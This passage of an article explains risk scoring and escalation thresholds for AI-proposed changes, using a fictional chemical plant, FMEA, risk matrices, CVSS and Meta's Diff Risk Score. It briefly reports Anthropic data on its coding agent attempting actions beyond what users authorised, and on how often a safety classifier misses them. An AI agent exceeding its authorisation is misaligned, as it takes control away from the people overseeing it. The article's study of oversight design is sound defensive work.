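# Risk scores and escalation thresholds for AI-assisted technical design

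## What risk scores, tiers and escalation thresholds are

A risk score is a number, or an ordered grade such as low, medium or high, that represents how much harm a proposal may do, how likely the harm is, or both. In AI-assisted technical design, a proposal is a design, code change or action that an AI system has suggested but that has not yet taken effect. Organisations use the score to decide how to handle the proposal. They divide the scale into tiers, which are bands of scores that share one procedure. An escalation threshold is the score at which a proposal moves to a stricter tier.

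People handle proposals above the lowest tier. The human principal has authority over the work and is accountable for approving a proposal. Outside reviewers are independent of the team that made the proposal, and may work for another department, another company or a regulator.

### One proposal on its way through

Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI assistant to propose changes to its control software and piping. The assistant proposes raising the alarm level on a storage tank from 80% full to 90%, because the alarm keeps sounding during ordinary filling. A scoring program gives the change a risk score of 55 on a scale from 0 to 100.

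The plant has two thresholds, at 30 and 70. If the change had scored 20, it would have gone live with only a log entry. It scored 55, so it waits for the human principal, here the process engineer responsible for the tank. She calculates that the tank takes five minutes to go from 90% to overflowing, while the operators need seven to reach the inlet valve and close it, so she refuses the change. The score included none of this reasoning and only sent the change to someone who could do the calculation. A score of 75 would have sent it past her to reviewers outside the plant.

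Some changes should be escalated whatever their score, and a rule that requires this is called a hard trigger. For example, the plant could require outside review whenever the assistant proposes removing the automatic shut-off on the inlet pump, even if the change scores only 5.

Real schemes follow the same outline and differ most in the middle tier. AWS's guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into autonomous, notify and approve tiers. In the notify tier, the agent goes ahead and an operator is told. The agent waits for permission only in the approve tier, where the reviewer should get a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and a history of its actions so far. If nobody answers in time, the request passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default.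 *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a middle tier in which a human reads the change after it has gone live. Reviewing afterwards is sensible when someone can undo the change the next morning, but it would be a poor choice for the storage tank, which could overflow that night.

The number of tiers depends on how many different procedures an organisation is willing to run, and it need not be three. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), an earlier paper from Meta, describes four levels of gating, from green, where nothing stops a change, to red.

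The score and the thresholds are separate, and different people can manage them. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), a language model produces one risk score per code change, and a separate policy decides whether that score leads to a block, an extra review or a warning. A team whose product breaks often can therefore set a different threshold from a team whose product rarely breaks, without rebuilding the scorer. The same score can also be used for both low-risk and high-risk changes. Meta lets some changes with low scores skip human review, while Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues used the same score in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* to test an extra reviewer for the riskiest 5% of changes, along with a warning that the change's author could dismiss by giving a reason.

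### Harm, confidence and verdicts

A score of 8 out of 10 can mean that a proposal should go up a tier, if the score measures harm, or that it can go through, if the score measures the scorer's confidence that the proposal is safe. Meta's system uses both kinds of score. Its Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change) estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Its language-model reviewer also reports a confidence from 1 to 10, and accepts a change automatically only if that confidence is at least 8 and every part of the change is in a category Meta considers safe. The change must also have a low enough Diff Risk Score.

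Harm scores and confidence differ most clearly when the scorer lacks information. Suppose the plant's assistant proposes a new pipe run and the drawing omits the pressure rating. The scorer may return a low harm score because nothing in the drawing looks dangerous, and a low confidence because it could not check the rating. A scheme that uses only the harm score would release the pipe run. Low confidence is a reason for human review, whatever the harm score.

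Even a pure harm score can be a rank rather than a probability. Meta expresses the Diff Risk Score as a percentile, so a threshold of P20 admits the safest 20% of changes. A change at the 20th percentile looks safer than most others, but its chance of causing an incident could be one in a hundred or one in a million.

Other systems return only a verdict, without a number, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that checks the commands of the company's coding agent before they run. Its first pass answers only yes or no to blocking. Anthropic made this pass strict by instructing the model to err on the side of blocking, and a second pass with a different final instruction reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer that approves low-risk actions, and also high-risk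 ones if the user has given enough authorisation, so an approval doesn't mean that the risk was low.

Developers can also get a score from a model that gives only a verdict. The model in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* answers with a single 0 or 1, but its developers compute a score from the weight it gave to each of the two possible answers, so they can still set a threshold.

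### Counting the errors

The plant's assistant proposes 10,000 changes over a year, of which 100 would be hazardous if they went live without review. For simplicity, "review" here means either sign-off or outside review. The scorer flags 83 of the hazardous changes and 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 83 | 40 | 123 |
| Released without review | 17 | 9,860 | 9,877 |
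| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all proposals that are hazardous, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of hazardous proposals that the scorer flags, 83%, and the miss rate is the remaining 17%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless proposals that the scorer flags, 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%.

The scorer releases 17 of the 100 hazardous changes, a miss rate of 17%. Dividing those 17 misses by the wrong total, the 9,877 released changes, gives 0.17%, and a seller could truthfully advertise that only about one released change in 580 is dangerous. Overall accuracy is even less useful. The scorer sorts 9,943 proposals correctly, or 99.4%, but a scorer that never flagged anything would be correct 99% of the time.

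The plant is fictional, but its error rates come from Anthropic's measurements. Anthropic found a 0.4% false-alarm rate on 10,000 real commands from its own staff, and a 17% miss rate on 52 real cases in which its agent had tried to go beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, so a plant with the same scorer should be ready for about 9 to 30 missed hazards a year. This range assumes the scorer works as well on valves as on shell commands, which nobody has shown.

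The base rate matters as much as either error rate, and it is often the number people know least about. Kurup, Suh and colleagues found in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* that about 5% of code changes released to production at Amazon's streaming service led to an incident serious enough for a formal report. If the plant had that base rate and the same scorer, there would be 500 hazards a year, of which the scorer would flag 415 and miss 85. With 10 hazards a year, reviewers would receive about 49 flagged changes, of which only eight would be hazardous. Five alarms in six would then be false, and a reviewer could reasonably start to doubt the scorer even though it is no worse than before.

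Whoever sets the threshold also has to choose between missing more risky changes and sending more safe ones to review, and that choice gets harder as reviewers get busier. Kurup and colleagues built their scorer to flag changes for a human and never to block them by itself, so they chose a threshold that catches more risky changes but causes some needless reviews.

A reviewer still has to recognise each of the 83 flagged hazards. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see, and the company reports that over time people stop paying close attention. Well over 17 hazards could therefore reach the plant.

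### Why organisations are adopting them

AI systems have made proposals easier to produce, but reviewers' time is as limited as before. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the amount of code in each change that a human put into production grew by 105.9% in a year. The number of changes per developer grew by 51%, with AI agents behind more than 80% of that increase. If the two figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code as the year before. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. These figures come from Meta, in a paper that presents its own remedy, but outsiders have found much the same thing elsewhere.

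*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis. The number of pull requests (bundles of code changes that a developer submits for review) grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by automated tools rose from about 19% to about 84%.

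The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in code quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses incidents and slow decay. The data also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code.

Two surveys also suggest that review capacity is strained. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Only about 9% of the people invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026)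 reports a smaller survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. This survey deserves less weight because a company that sells automated code review paid for it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain most of it.

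Newman and colleagues found no sign that developers who used AI for review had less trouble keeping up with AI-written work. If anything, they had slightly more, perhaps because the most overloaded people are the first to use it. A risk score instead helps people choose which proposals they can skip. If a careful review at the plant takes half an hour, reading all 10,000 proposals takes 5,000 hours a year, while reading the 123 flagged ones takes about 62.

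Seventeen hazards still get through without anyone looking at them, and whether that is acceptable depends on what the plant would otherwise do. Anthropic says similarly that its own 17% is a big improvement for a user who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for one who read every command carefully. If the assistant triples its output and every rate stays the same, the number of hazards that get through rises to 51.

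### How far the software evidence reaches

Nearly all the direct evidence on these schemes comes from software, and it is not yet clear whether it applies to physical design. Adams and colleagues warn that their criteria may not suit fields where changes are larger, testing is less reliable or releases are less gradual. Piping fits that description. Meta can release a change to a few machines, watch the logs and roll it back. A contractor who has welded a pipe in the wrong place cannot do this, and may not notice the mistake until there is a leak.

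Training data is also scarce. Kurup and colleagues trained their scorer on 149 code changes that they had linked to incidents, but a single plant is unlikely to ever have that many accidents. A plant's control software is closer to Meta's case than its pipes are, because an engineer can test the software in simulation and restore the old version. Even so, a bad version can overfill a tank before anyone replaces it. Anthropic advises against using its classifier in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

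## Choosing what the score measures and how its parts combine

The designer of a risk-scoring program chooses which properties of a proposal to rate and which rule combines the ratings into one number or grade. Both choices shaped the score of 55 that the plant's program gave to the storage-tank alarm. A poor choice at either step can put a dangerous proposal in the wrong tier, even when every rating is accurate.

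### What each component adds

Severity is how bad the harm would be. If a score leaves it out, a mislabelled button on an operator's screen can outrank a disabled shut-off valve because labels go wrong more often. Scores that estimate only the chance of an incident, as Meta's does, have this weakness. A company can limit it by counting only serious incidents, as Kurup and colleagues did at Amazon.

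Leaving out likelihood has the opposite effect. Almost any change near the tank could in principle cause an overflow, so almost every change would go to the top tier. The base score of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for rating software flaws, also leaves out likelihood, and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that it measures severity, not risk. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of software flaws that attackers exploit at only 2% to 7%. A security team that ranks flaws by severity alone will probably spend most of its time on ones that nobody attacks.

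Difficulty of detection is how hard it is to notice a fault before it does harm. If the plant's score leaves it out, a wrong unit that shows up in the first simulation counts the same as a slow leak under insulation. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that a hazard is no less severe because someone can detect it. That is true of severity, but detection can still prevent the harm if it leaves enough time to act. The tank alarm at 90% would have detected every overfill, but too late for the operators to close the valve. A detection rating should therefore measure whether someone can notice the fault in time to prevent the harm.

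A control setting is easier to reverse than a weld. AWS's tiers depend partly on reversibility, but many older schemes don't include it. The current version of CVSS has a Recovery metric, but it is supplemental, and the MetaCPAN documentation for a CVSS program explains that such metrics don't modify the final score. A designer could instead include reversibility in severity by rating the harm that remains after recovery. That keeps the scheme small, but a reviewer who sees a 6 can't tell whether the harm is moderate and permanent or serious and brief.

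How much of the system a change affects matters most for shared parts. If forty valves run the same control routine, a small edit to it changes how all forty are controlled, but a scorer that reads only the edited lines may count only one change. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and rate each one, has a similar weakness. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method tends to overlook failures at the interfaces between subsystems.

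A single rating doesn't show how uncertain it is. A likelihood of 5 might come from ten years of maintenance records or from a guess, and Krisper points out that nobody can tell which from the final score. One remedy is to rate whatever is unknown at its worst value. CVSS version 4 does this for facts about active threats and the user's own environment, and analysts can lower the score once they have the information. The drawback is more false alarms from proposals whose only fault is poor documentation.

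Adding components also has a drawback. Krisper notes that if two ratings always rise and fall together, the second adds no new information, and a sum or product will count the same thing twice. Severity and extent overlap this way if the severity scale already counts how many people a fault could hurt.

### Multiplying ratings

The oldest widely used combination rule is the risk priority number (RPN) from FMEA. Engineers rate severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection from 1 to 10, where a detection rating of 10 means the failure is almost impossible to catch in advance. The RPN is the product of the three ratings, so it ranges from 1 to 1,000.

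Suppose the plant's assistant proposes two changes. A fault in the first could release toxic gas and kill an operator (severity 10), but it would rarely happen (2) and is moderately hard to detect (5). A fault in the second could clog a filter and spoil part of a batch (severity 4). It would happen more often (5) and is just as hard to detect (5).

10 × 2 × 5 = 100
4 × 5 × 5 = 100

No threshold can separate the two changes. Either both go to a human or neither does.

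The ratings are ordinal, so they give only an order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. An article in Quality Digest compares this to temperature, where dividing 60°F by 80°F gives a meaningless ratio of 0.75. The same temperatures in Celsius, about 15.6° and 26.7°, give 0.58.

With ratings, the arbitrary choice of numbers can change which proposal comes first. If the filter fault happened slightly more often, its ratings would be 4, 6 and 5, and its RPN of 120 would put it ahead of the gas release, which scores 100. But if the plant had labelled its worst severity grade 20 instead of 10, the gas release would score 200 and come first, even though the order of the grades and every engineer's judgment would be the same.

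Multiplication also leaves most of the scale empty. There are 1,000 ways to choose three ratings, but only 220 different sets, because order doesn't affect the product. Many of those sets share a product. For example, 1 × 6 × 10, 2 × 3 × 10, 2 × 5 × 6 and 3 × 4 × 5 all give 60. As a result, only 120 of the 1,000 values on the scale can occur. Numbers such as 11, 13 and 22 never occur, because no rating has a prime factor larger than 7.

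*A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* (Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi, 2019) shows that the possible risk priority numbers (RPNs) are unevenly distributed. The highest is 1,000 and the next is 900, so a plant could move its threshold from 910 to 990 without affecting any proposal. By contrast, 60, 72 and 120 each arise in 24 ways. The effect of one rating also depends on the other two. If occurrence and detection are both 8, one more point of severity adds 64 to the RPN, but if both are 1, it adds only 1. Some scores are therefore easy to push across a threshold by changing one rating slightly.

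### Adding ratings

Adding the ratings is justified in one case, when each step on a scale stands for a tenfold increase, so that an occurrence of 4 means ten times as often as a 3. The ratings are then logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international standard for FMEA, includes a sum of the three ratings for scales like this. With this sum, the gas release scores 17 and the original filter fault scores 14, a difference that represents a factor of 1,000.

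This works only if a step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor on every scale. Krisper warns that if one scale is linear and another logarithmic, a step on either changes the total equally, although the real change in risk may be far larger for one than for the other. Severity is hard to scale this way because few people would say how many spoiled batches equal one death.

Ciani and colleagues find that the sum takes every whole number from 3 to 30, but up to 75 combinations of ratings share a value. They also report that five levels per scale suit several manufacturing fields better than ten, because engineers often can't tell ten levels apart.

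The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, also adds its ratings, which cover severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability by the driver. A total of 6 or less brings no special safety requirements, and totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 lead to four increasingly strict levels. Krisper objects to the boundaries between levels because someone who argues one borderline rating down by a point can move a product from the strictest level to the next strictest, which he estimates would halve the development effort.

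### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour or grade, typically green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Anyone who ranks risks by colour implicitly assumes that the colours follow the product of likelihood and severity.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because so many pairs share a grade or fall in overlapping grades. They can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

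Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks count as frequent, the highest frequency grade. The first is rated medium because an ounce of fuel is negligible, and the second is rated high because ten pounds is at least marginal. But the first machine leaks 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, so the machine that leaks more than five times as much gets the lower rating. An analyst could avoid this by treating a week's leakage as one event, but the matrix has no rule about which way to count.

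A better choice of colours can't fully solve the problem. If risk is likelihood times severity, points of equal risk lie on a curve, but the cells of a matrix are rectangles, so every curve cuts through cells that also contain larger and smaller risks. Cox asked which colourings keep red above green, prevent a jump from green straight to red, and colour the extremes consistently. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late blog, 2009) goes through the proof. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets these conditions. The whole lowest-likelihood row and the whole lowest-severity column are green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the rest are yellow.

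That colouring is consistent but would still be bad for the plant. If the rows divide likelihood into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible accident falls in the bottom row and is coloured green.

A risk matrix does worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. A well-run plant should expect this pattern because it has already worked to prevent its worst accidents. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has scales running from 0 to 1, both split at 0.5, and likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low, and its risk (severity times likelihood) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.035. In this example, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so choosing at random would be a better way to decide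 which of the two is riskier.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on real hazards, using twelve infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The matrix ranked the infections correctly even though severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). It reversed some rankings only after the researchers added invented hazards based on a curve fitted to the data. None of the real infections fell in the two highest categories, so the test was fairly easy. Even so, the matrix put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 together in the low category.

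Defenders of the risk matrix mostly accept the mathematical criticisms but argue that it is useful in meetings. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that a matrix keeps a workshop on track and prompts discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, provided that the result only informs the decision.

This is a reasonable defence of a matrix that people discuss in a meeting, but not of one inside an automatic release system. If green means that a change goes live with only a log entry, nobody holds the discussion that was supposed to correct the colour. The problem is worse because the plant releases thousands of low-rated changes a year. According to the international risk-assessment guidance that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, one limit of matrices is that users can't say how many low risks amount to a medium one.

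### How a CVSS base score is computed

CVSS is a more elaborate way to turn ordinal answers into a number. An analyst answers eight questions about a software flaw. Four are about how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker must be (attack vector, AV), how complex the attack is (attack complexity, AC), which access rights it needs (privileges required, PR) and whether a user has to help (user interaction, UI). Three are about whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality, C), alter it (integrity, I) or stop the system (availability, A). The eighth, scope, is about whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component.

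The standard assigns a number to each answer. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* then combine the numbers as follows when the scope doesn't change:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

Suppose a flaw in the plant's control server lets anyone on the network shut the server down, with a simple attack that needs no password and no help from a user. The attacker can't read or change any data. The impact values are C = 0, I = 0 and A = 0.56, so impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The exploitability values are 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. Their product is 0.473, so exploitability is 8.22 × 0.473 = 3.89. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to a score of 7.5.

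If the attacker could also read and alter everything, C and I would be 0.56 as well. Impact would then rise to 5.87 and the score to 9.8. The first complete loss adds 3.60 points, the second 1.58 and the third 0.70. The formula therefore lies between adding the three losses and taking the worst.

The flaw would have a base score of 7.5 whether the server controlled the tank's shut-off valve or displayed the canteen menu. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* explains that the base score reflects a reasonable worst case across different installations. The plant can adjust the score using separate environmental metrics.

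Constants such as 6.42 and 8.22 come from fitting a formula to opinions about severity. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how the standard's maintainers sorted a set of real flaws into five severity levels, gave each level a range of scores and built an equation to put most flaws in the right range. Mell and colleagues asked twelve of the maintainers' experts to compare 66 combinations of answers, which cover 90% of the flaws in the main US database. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and 0.40 at most, from the closest set of scores that fully matched the experts' combined judgment.

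The formula therefore closely reproduces its makers' opinions, but this does not show that it predicts harm. NIST (2022) acknowledges that there was no ground truth to base the scores on.

In version 4 the maintainers stopped relying on a formula of this kind. They used simple rules to group about 15 million combinations of answers into 270 sets, had experts compare the sets and ordered them from least to most severe. One of these rules, as written in a CVSS program in the Linux distribution Debian, sorts flaws into three levels. A flaw goes in the most serious level if an attacker can reach it over the network, needs no access rights and needs no help from a user. It goes in the least serious level if none of these three conditions is true, or if the attacker must physically touch the machine.

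### Replacing the formula with a table

The American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, took a similar step in their joint 2019 FMEA handbook. Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they no longer have to multiply the ratings. They look up the combination in a table that gives an Action Priority of high, medium or low. The table puts most weight on severity, less on occurrence and least on detection. The gas release from the earlier example gets a medium priority and the filter fault a low one.

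SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) goes further and uses a decision tree instead of a 1-to-10 scale. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and Carnegie Mellon University developed it for software flaws. As Al Haddad and colleagues describe it, an analyst assesses whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much harm it would do to the organisation's mission or to people's wellbeing. The answers lead to one of four outcomes: Track (the flaw can wait), Track* (it needs closer watching), Attend (someone should take some action), or Act (the organisation should fix it at once).

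Under SSVC, a serious flaw that attackers are already using against a power station would probably be assigned Act, while the same flaw at a leisure centre could be assigned a less urgent decision. A CVSS score doesn't come with a recommended action. Al Haddad and colleagues note that analysts often use a fixed cut-off such as 7.0, which would treat the tank's server and the canteen's server alike. SSVC takes more work, because someone has to answer the question about mission and wellbeing separately for each organisation.

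### Which rule to use

The differences are easiest to see on the same ratings. The first two rows below are the gas release and the filter fault, and the other two each have an RPN of 120.

| Severity, occurrence, detection | Product | Sum | Highest rating | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 5 | 100 | 17 | 10 | medium |
| 4, 5, 5 | 100 | 14 | 5 | low |
| 10, 6, 2 | 120 | 18 | 10 | high |
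| 2, 6, 10 | 120 | 18 | 10 | low |

The last two rows contain the same three numbers in a different order, so any rule that treats the ratings alike gives a probable death the same score as a hidden nuisance. The scheme needs either different weights for the ratings or a table that depends on which rating has which value.

Multiplying is the right rule for real quantities when harm requires all of them together. A 1% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000, and that figure means the same thing in every plant. Krisper argues for replacing ratings with estimates like this, with uncertainty ranges. He is developing such a tool, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind his argument. The numbers are hard to get for a new design. Expected loss also treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing a hundred people the same as a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing one, and a plant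 may well want outside review only for the first.

Adding the ratings suits logarithmic scales with equal steps and is easy to explain. But low ratings offset high ones, so a lethal failure rated 10, 1 and 1 totals 12, the same as a failure rated 4, 4 and 4.

Using the worst component's score as the overall score prevents this. It makes sense when each component would justify escalation by itself, such as danger to people, to the river or to the plant's structure. It makes little sense for likelihood, because a trivial fault that happens daily would get the highest score. Each added component also increases the number of proposals flagged. If six independent components each flag 5% of proposals, together they flag about 26%, which would mean some 2,600 reviews a year at the plant.

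A decision table can treat severity differently from likelihood, and it can include hard triggers as ordinary rows. An engineer who disagrees with a row can change it without affecting the others. But tables grow quickly. Six components with three levels each need 729 rows. CVSS version 4 groups its answers first to limit this growth. Tables are also hard to adjust finely. A manager who wants 10% fewer reviews can raise a numerical threshold slightly, whereas changing one row might move hundreds of proposals at once.

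Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, proposes a compromise: writing the three ratings side by side, severity first, to keep a detailed ranking without arithmetic. A failure rated 10, 2 and 5 would rank above any failure with a severity of 9. A reader of the article objected that 811 then outranks 799, although the second failure is only one grade less severe and is far more likely and harder to detect.

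Because the plant has few accidents to learn from, a small table is the easiest scheme to defend. It could choose the tier from severity, likelihood and reversibility, and give any unknown factor its worst rating. A sum or product of the ratings could still set the order in which the process engineer reads proposals, because a mistake in the order would delay a review but wouldn't let a proposal skip it.

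## Building a score from records of past failures

FMEA and CVSS scores depend on expert opinion about which factors matter. An organisation with enough recorded failures can instead train a statistical model on them to set each factor's weight. Meta's Diff Risk Score is the most fully documented example.

### Training a model on past changes

The first task is to link each incident to the change that caused it. When one of Meta's services fails, engineers must find and record the trigger, which may be one code change, several, or something else such as a hardware fault. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* that most researchers have no such records, so they guess the cause by blaming earlier changes to the same files, a method that can be very inaccurate.

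Next, the developers describe each change as it stood just before it went live. One version of Meta's model used about a dozen facts, including the size of the change, the number of files it touched, whether those files had been part of an earlier incident, and how many changes the author had made before. The timing matters because if a file's incident record included the incident the model is supposed to predict, the model would do far better in tests than in use.

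The developers then divide the records by date, training models on the earlier ones and testing them on the later ones. This imitates real use, where a score can be based only on past records. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* trained models on 855,282 changes that closed between January 2022 and May 2023, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused a serious incident. It tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, with 305 incidents.

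Harmful changes are so rare that a model could learn to label every change safe. To prevent this, the developers resampled the training data, but not the test data, to have five harmless changes for each harmful one.

The developers tried two main kinds of model. A logistic regression multiplies each fact about a change by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the weights that best fit past changes. A language model reads the change's title, test plan and code. They trained it further on past changes, each followed by a 1 if it had caused an incident and a 0 if not. They then used the probability the model gave to 1 as the score.

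This score is too high to use as a real probability. One change in six caused an incident in the resampled data, compared with about one in 430 in reality. Even if the model fits the resampled data perfectly, a change it scores at 50% has only about a 1.1% chance of causing an incident.

Converting scores to percentiles avoids the problem, because a percentile depends only on the order of the scores. Mockus and colleagues ran their model on three to six months of past changes and looked for the score that the desired share of those changes exceeded. If the plant does this with last year's 10,000 proposals and the 2,000th-lowest score is 0.04, then 0.04 becomes the P20 cut-off, and a new proposal that scores 0.03 is below it.

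A percentile depends on what the organisation used for comparison. If the plant's assistant begins to propose more dangerous changes, fewer will score below the 0.04 cut-off, which is the correct result. But if the plant recalculates the cut-off from recent proposals, 20% will qualify again, however dangerous they have become. Before adopting a new cut-off, the plant should check whether the underlying scores have risen.

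### What the models learn

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* reports how many of the 305 test incidents each model would have caught if Meta had held back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes.

| Model | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Smaller language model, no training on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| Larger language model, trained on incidents | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
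| Smaller language model, trained on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

Without training on incidents, the smaller language model was used only to summarise each change for a separate small classifier, and this did worse than the regression on a dozen simple facts. With that training, it beat a model more than twice its size, probably because it had also been trained on a large number of Meta's past code changes, while the larger one had been trained only on code and documentation. A language model can also detect that a change only adds comments, whereas the regression might flag that change because it touches a file with a bad history.

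Meta's developers used the language model's score as another input to the regression. If the language model fails to answer in time, they substitute the average score. This treats a missing score as ordinary risk, which is more lenient than CVSS version 4, which assumes the worst when a value is missing.

The weights in a regression show which facts predict incidents, but not how to prevent them. Mockus and colleagues found that a previous incident in the same files was the strongest predictor. They also found that changes with more reviewers and better test coverage were more likely to cause incidents, probably because engineers take extra care with code they think is dangerous. A developer could conclude from these weights that they should skip tests to lower a score. Many sets of predictors performed about equally well, so Meta could choose one that gave developers sensible ways to lower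 a score.

### Reading a catch rate

Adams and colleagues illustrate the Diff Risk Score with a model that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction*, report that about two in a thousand changes at Meta cause outages. At that rate, about 20 of every 10,000 changes would cause an incident. The model would flag 1,000 changes, including 12 of those 20, and the other 8 would be among the 9,000 it didn't flag.

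Flagged: 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%, or 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 times the average
Unflagged: 8 / 9,000 = 0.09%, or 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 times the average

A flagged change is 13.5 times as risky as an unflagged one, so the flag is useful for deciding what to read first. But 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless, and an unflagged change still has almost half the average risk.

The 60% catch rate is only an illustration. The best published measurement is 42.3%, which makes a flagged change 4.2 times as risky as average and an unflagged one 0.64 times as risky. The test included 305 incidents, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 48%. Meta may have improved the model since 2024, although Liu and colleagues still cite "over 40%" in July 2026.

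The model does better when it has to clear only half of all changes. The safer half contained 11.5% of the incidents, so a change in that half was about one-eighth as risky as one in the riskier half.

### The code freezes of 2023

Meta first used these models to relax its code freezes, which stopped most changes from going live during periods such as the holiday shopping season. In an earlier attempt to freeze only the risky parts, experts had listed the folders they considered most dangerous. Mockus and colleagues checked this list against past incidents and found that it would have held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of the harmful ones. A model that scored each change would have caught 60.8% of the harmful changes while holding back the same share of all changes.

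In July 2023, Meta used a simpler version, which scored files rather than changes, during three days of record traffic. It initially held back 26% of changes, but engineers could release a change by giving an accepted reason, and they released 8.8% of all changes this way. There were no serious incidents, but three days without one is weak evidence, because if incidents happened once every three days on average, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none.

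In a longer test the following winter, Meta held back 16% of changes, and engineers released 5.7% by giving a reason. Compared with the winter before, 42% more changes went live and incidents fell by 52%, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds.

The model probably doesn't account for all of this. In the historical check, holding back 27.3% of changes caught 60.8% of incidents, and holding back only 16% would have caught fewer. The previous winter also had freezes, so the model had to improve on those. Something else must have helped, such as better testing or a calmer season. Holding a change back may also only postpone its incident until January.

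Meta later reported that during a sensitive period in 2024, engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped. It reported "minimal production impact" but gave no incident count.

### How RADAR releases changes without review

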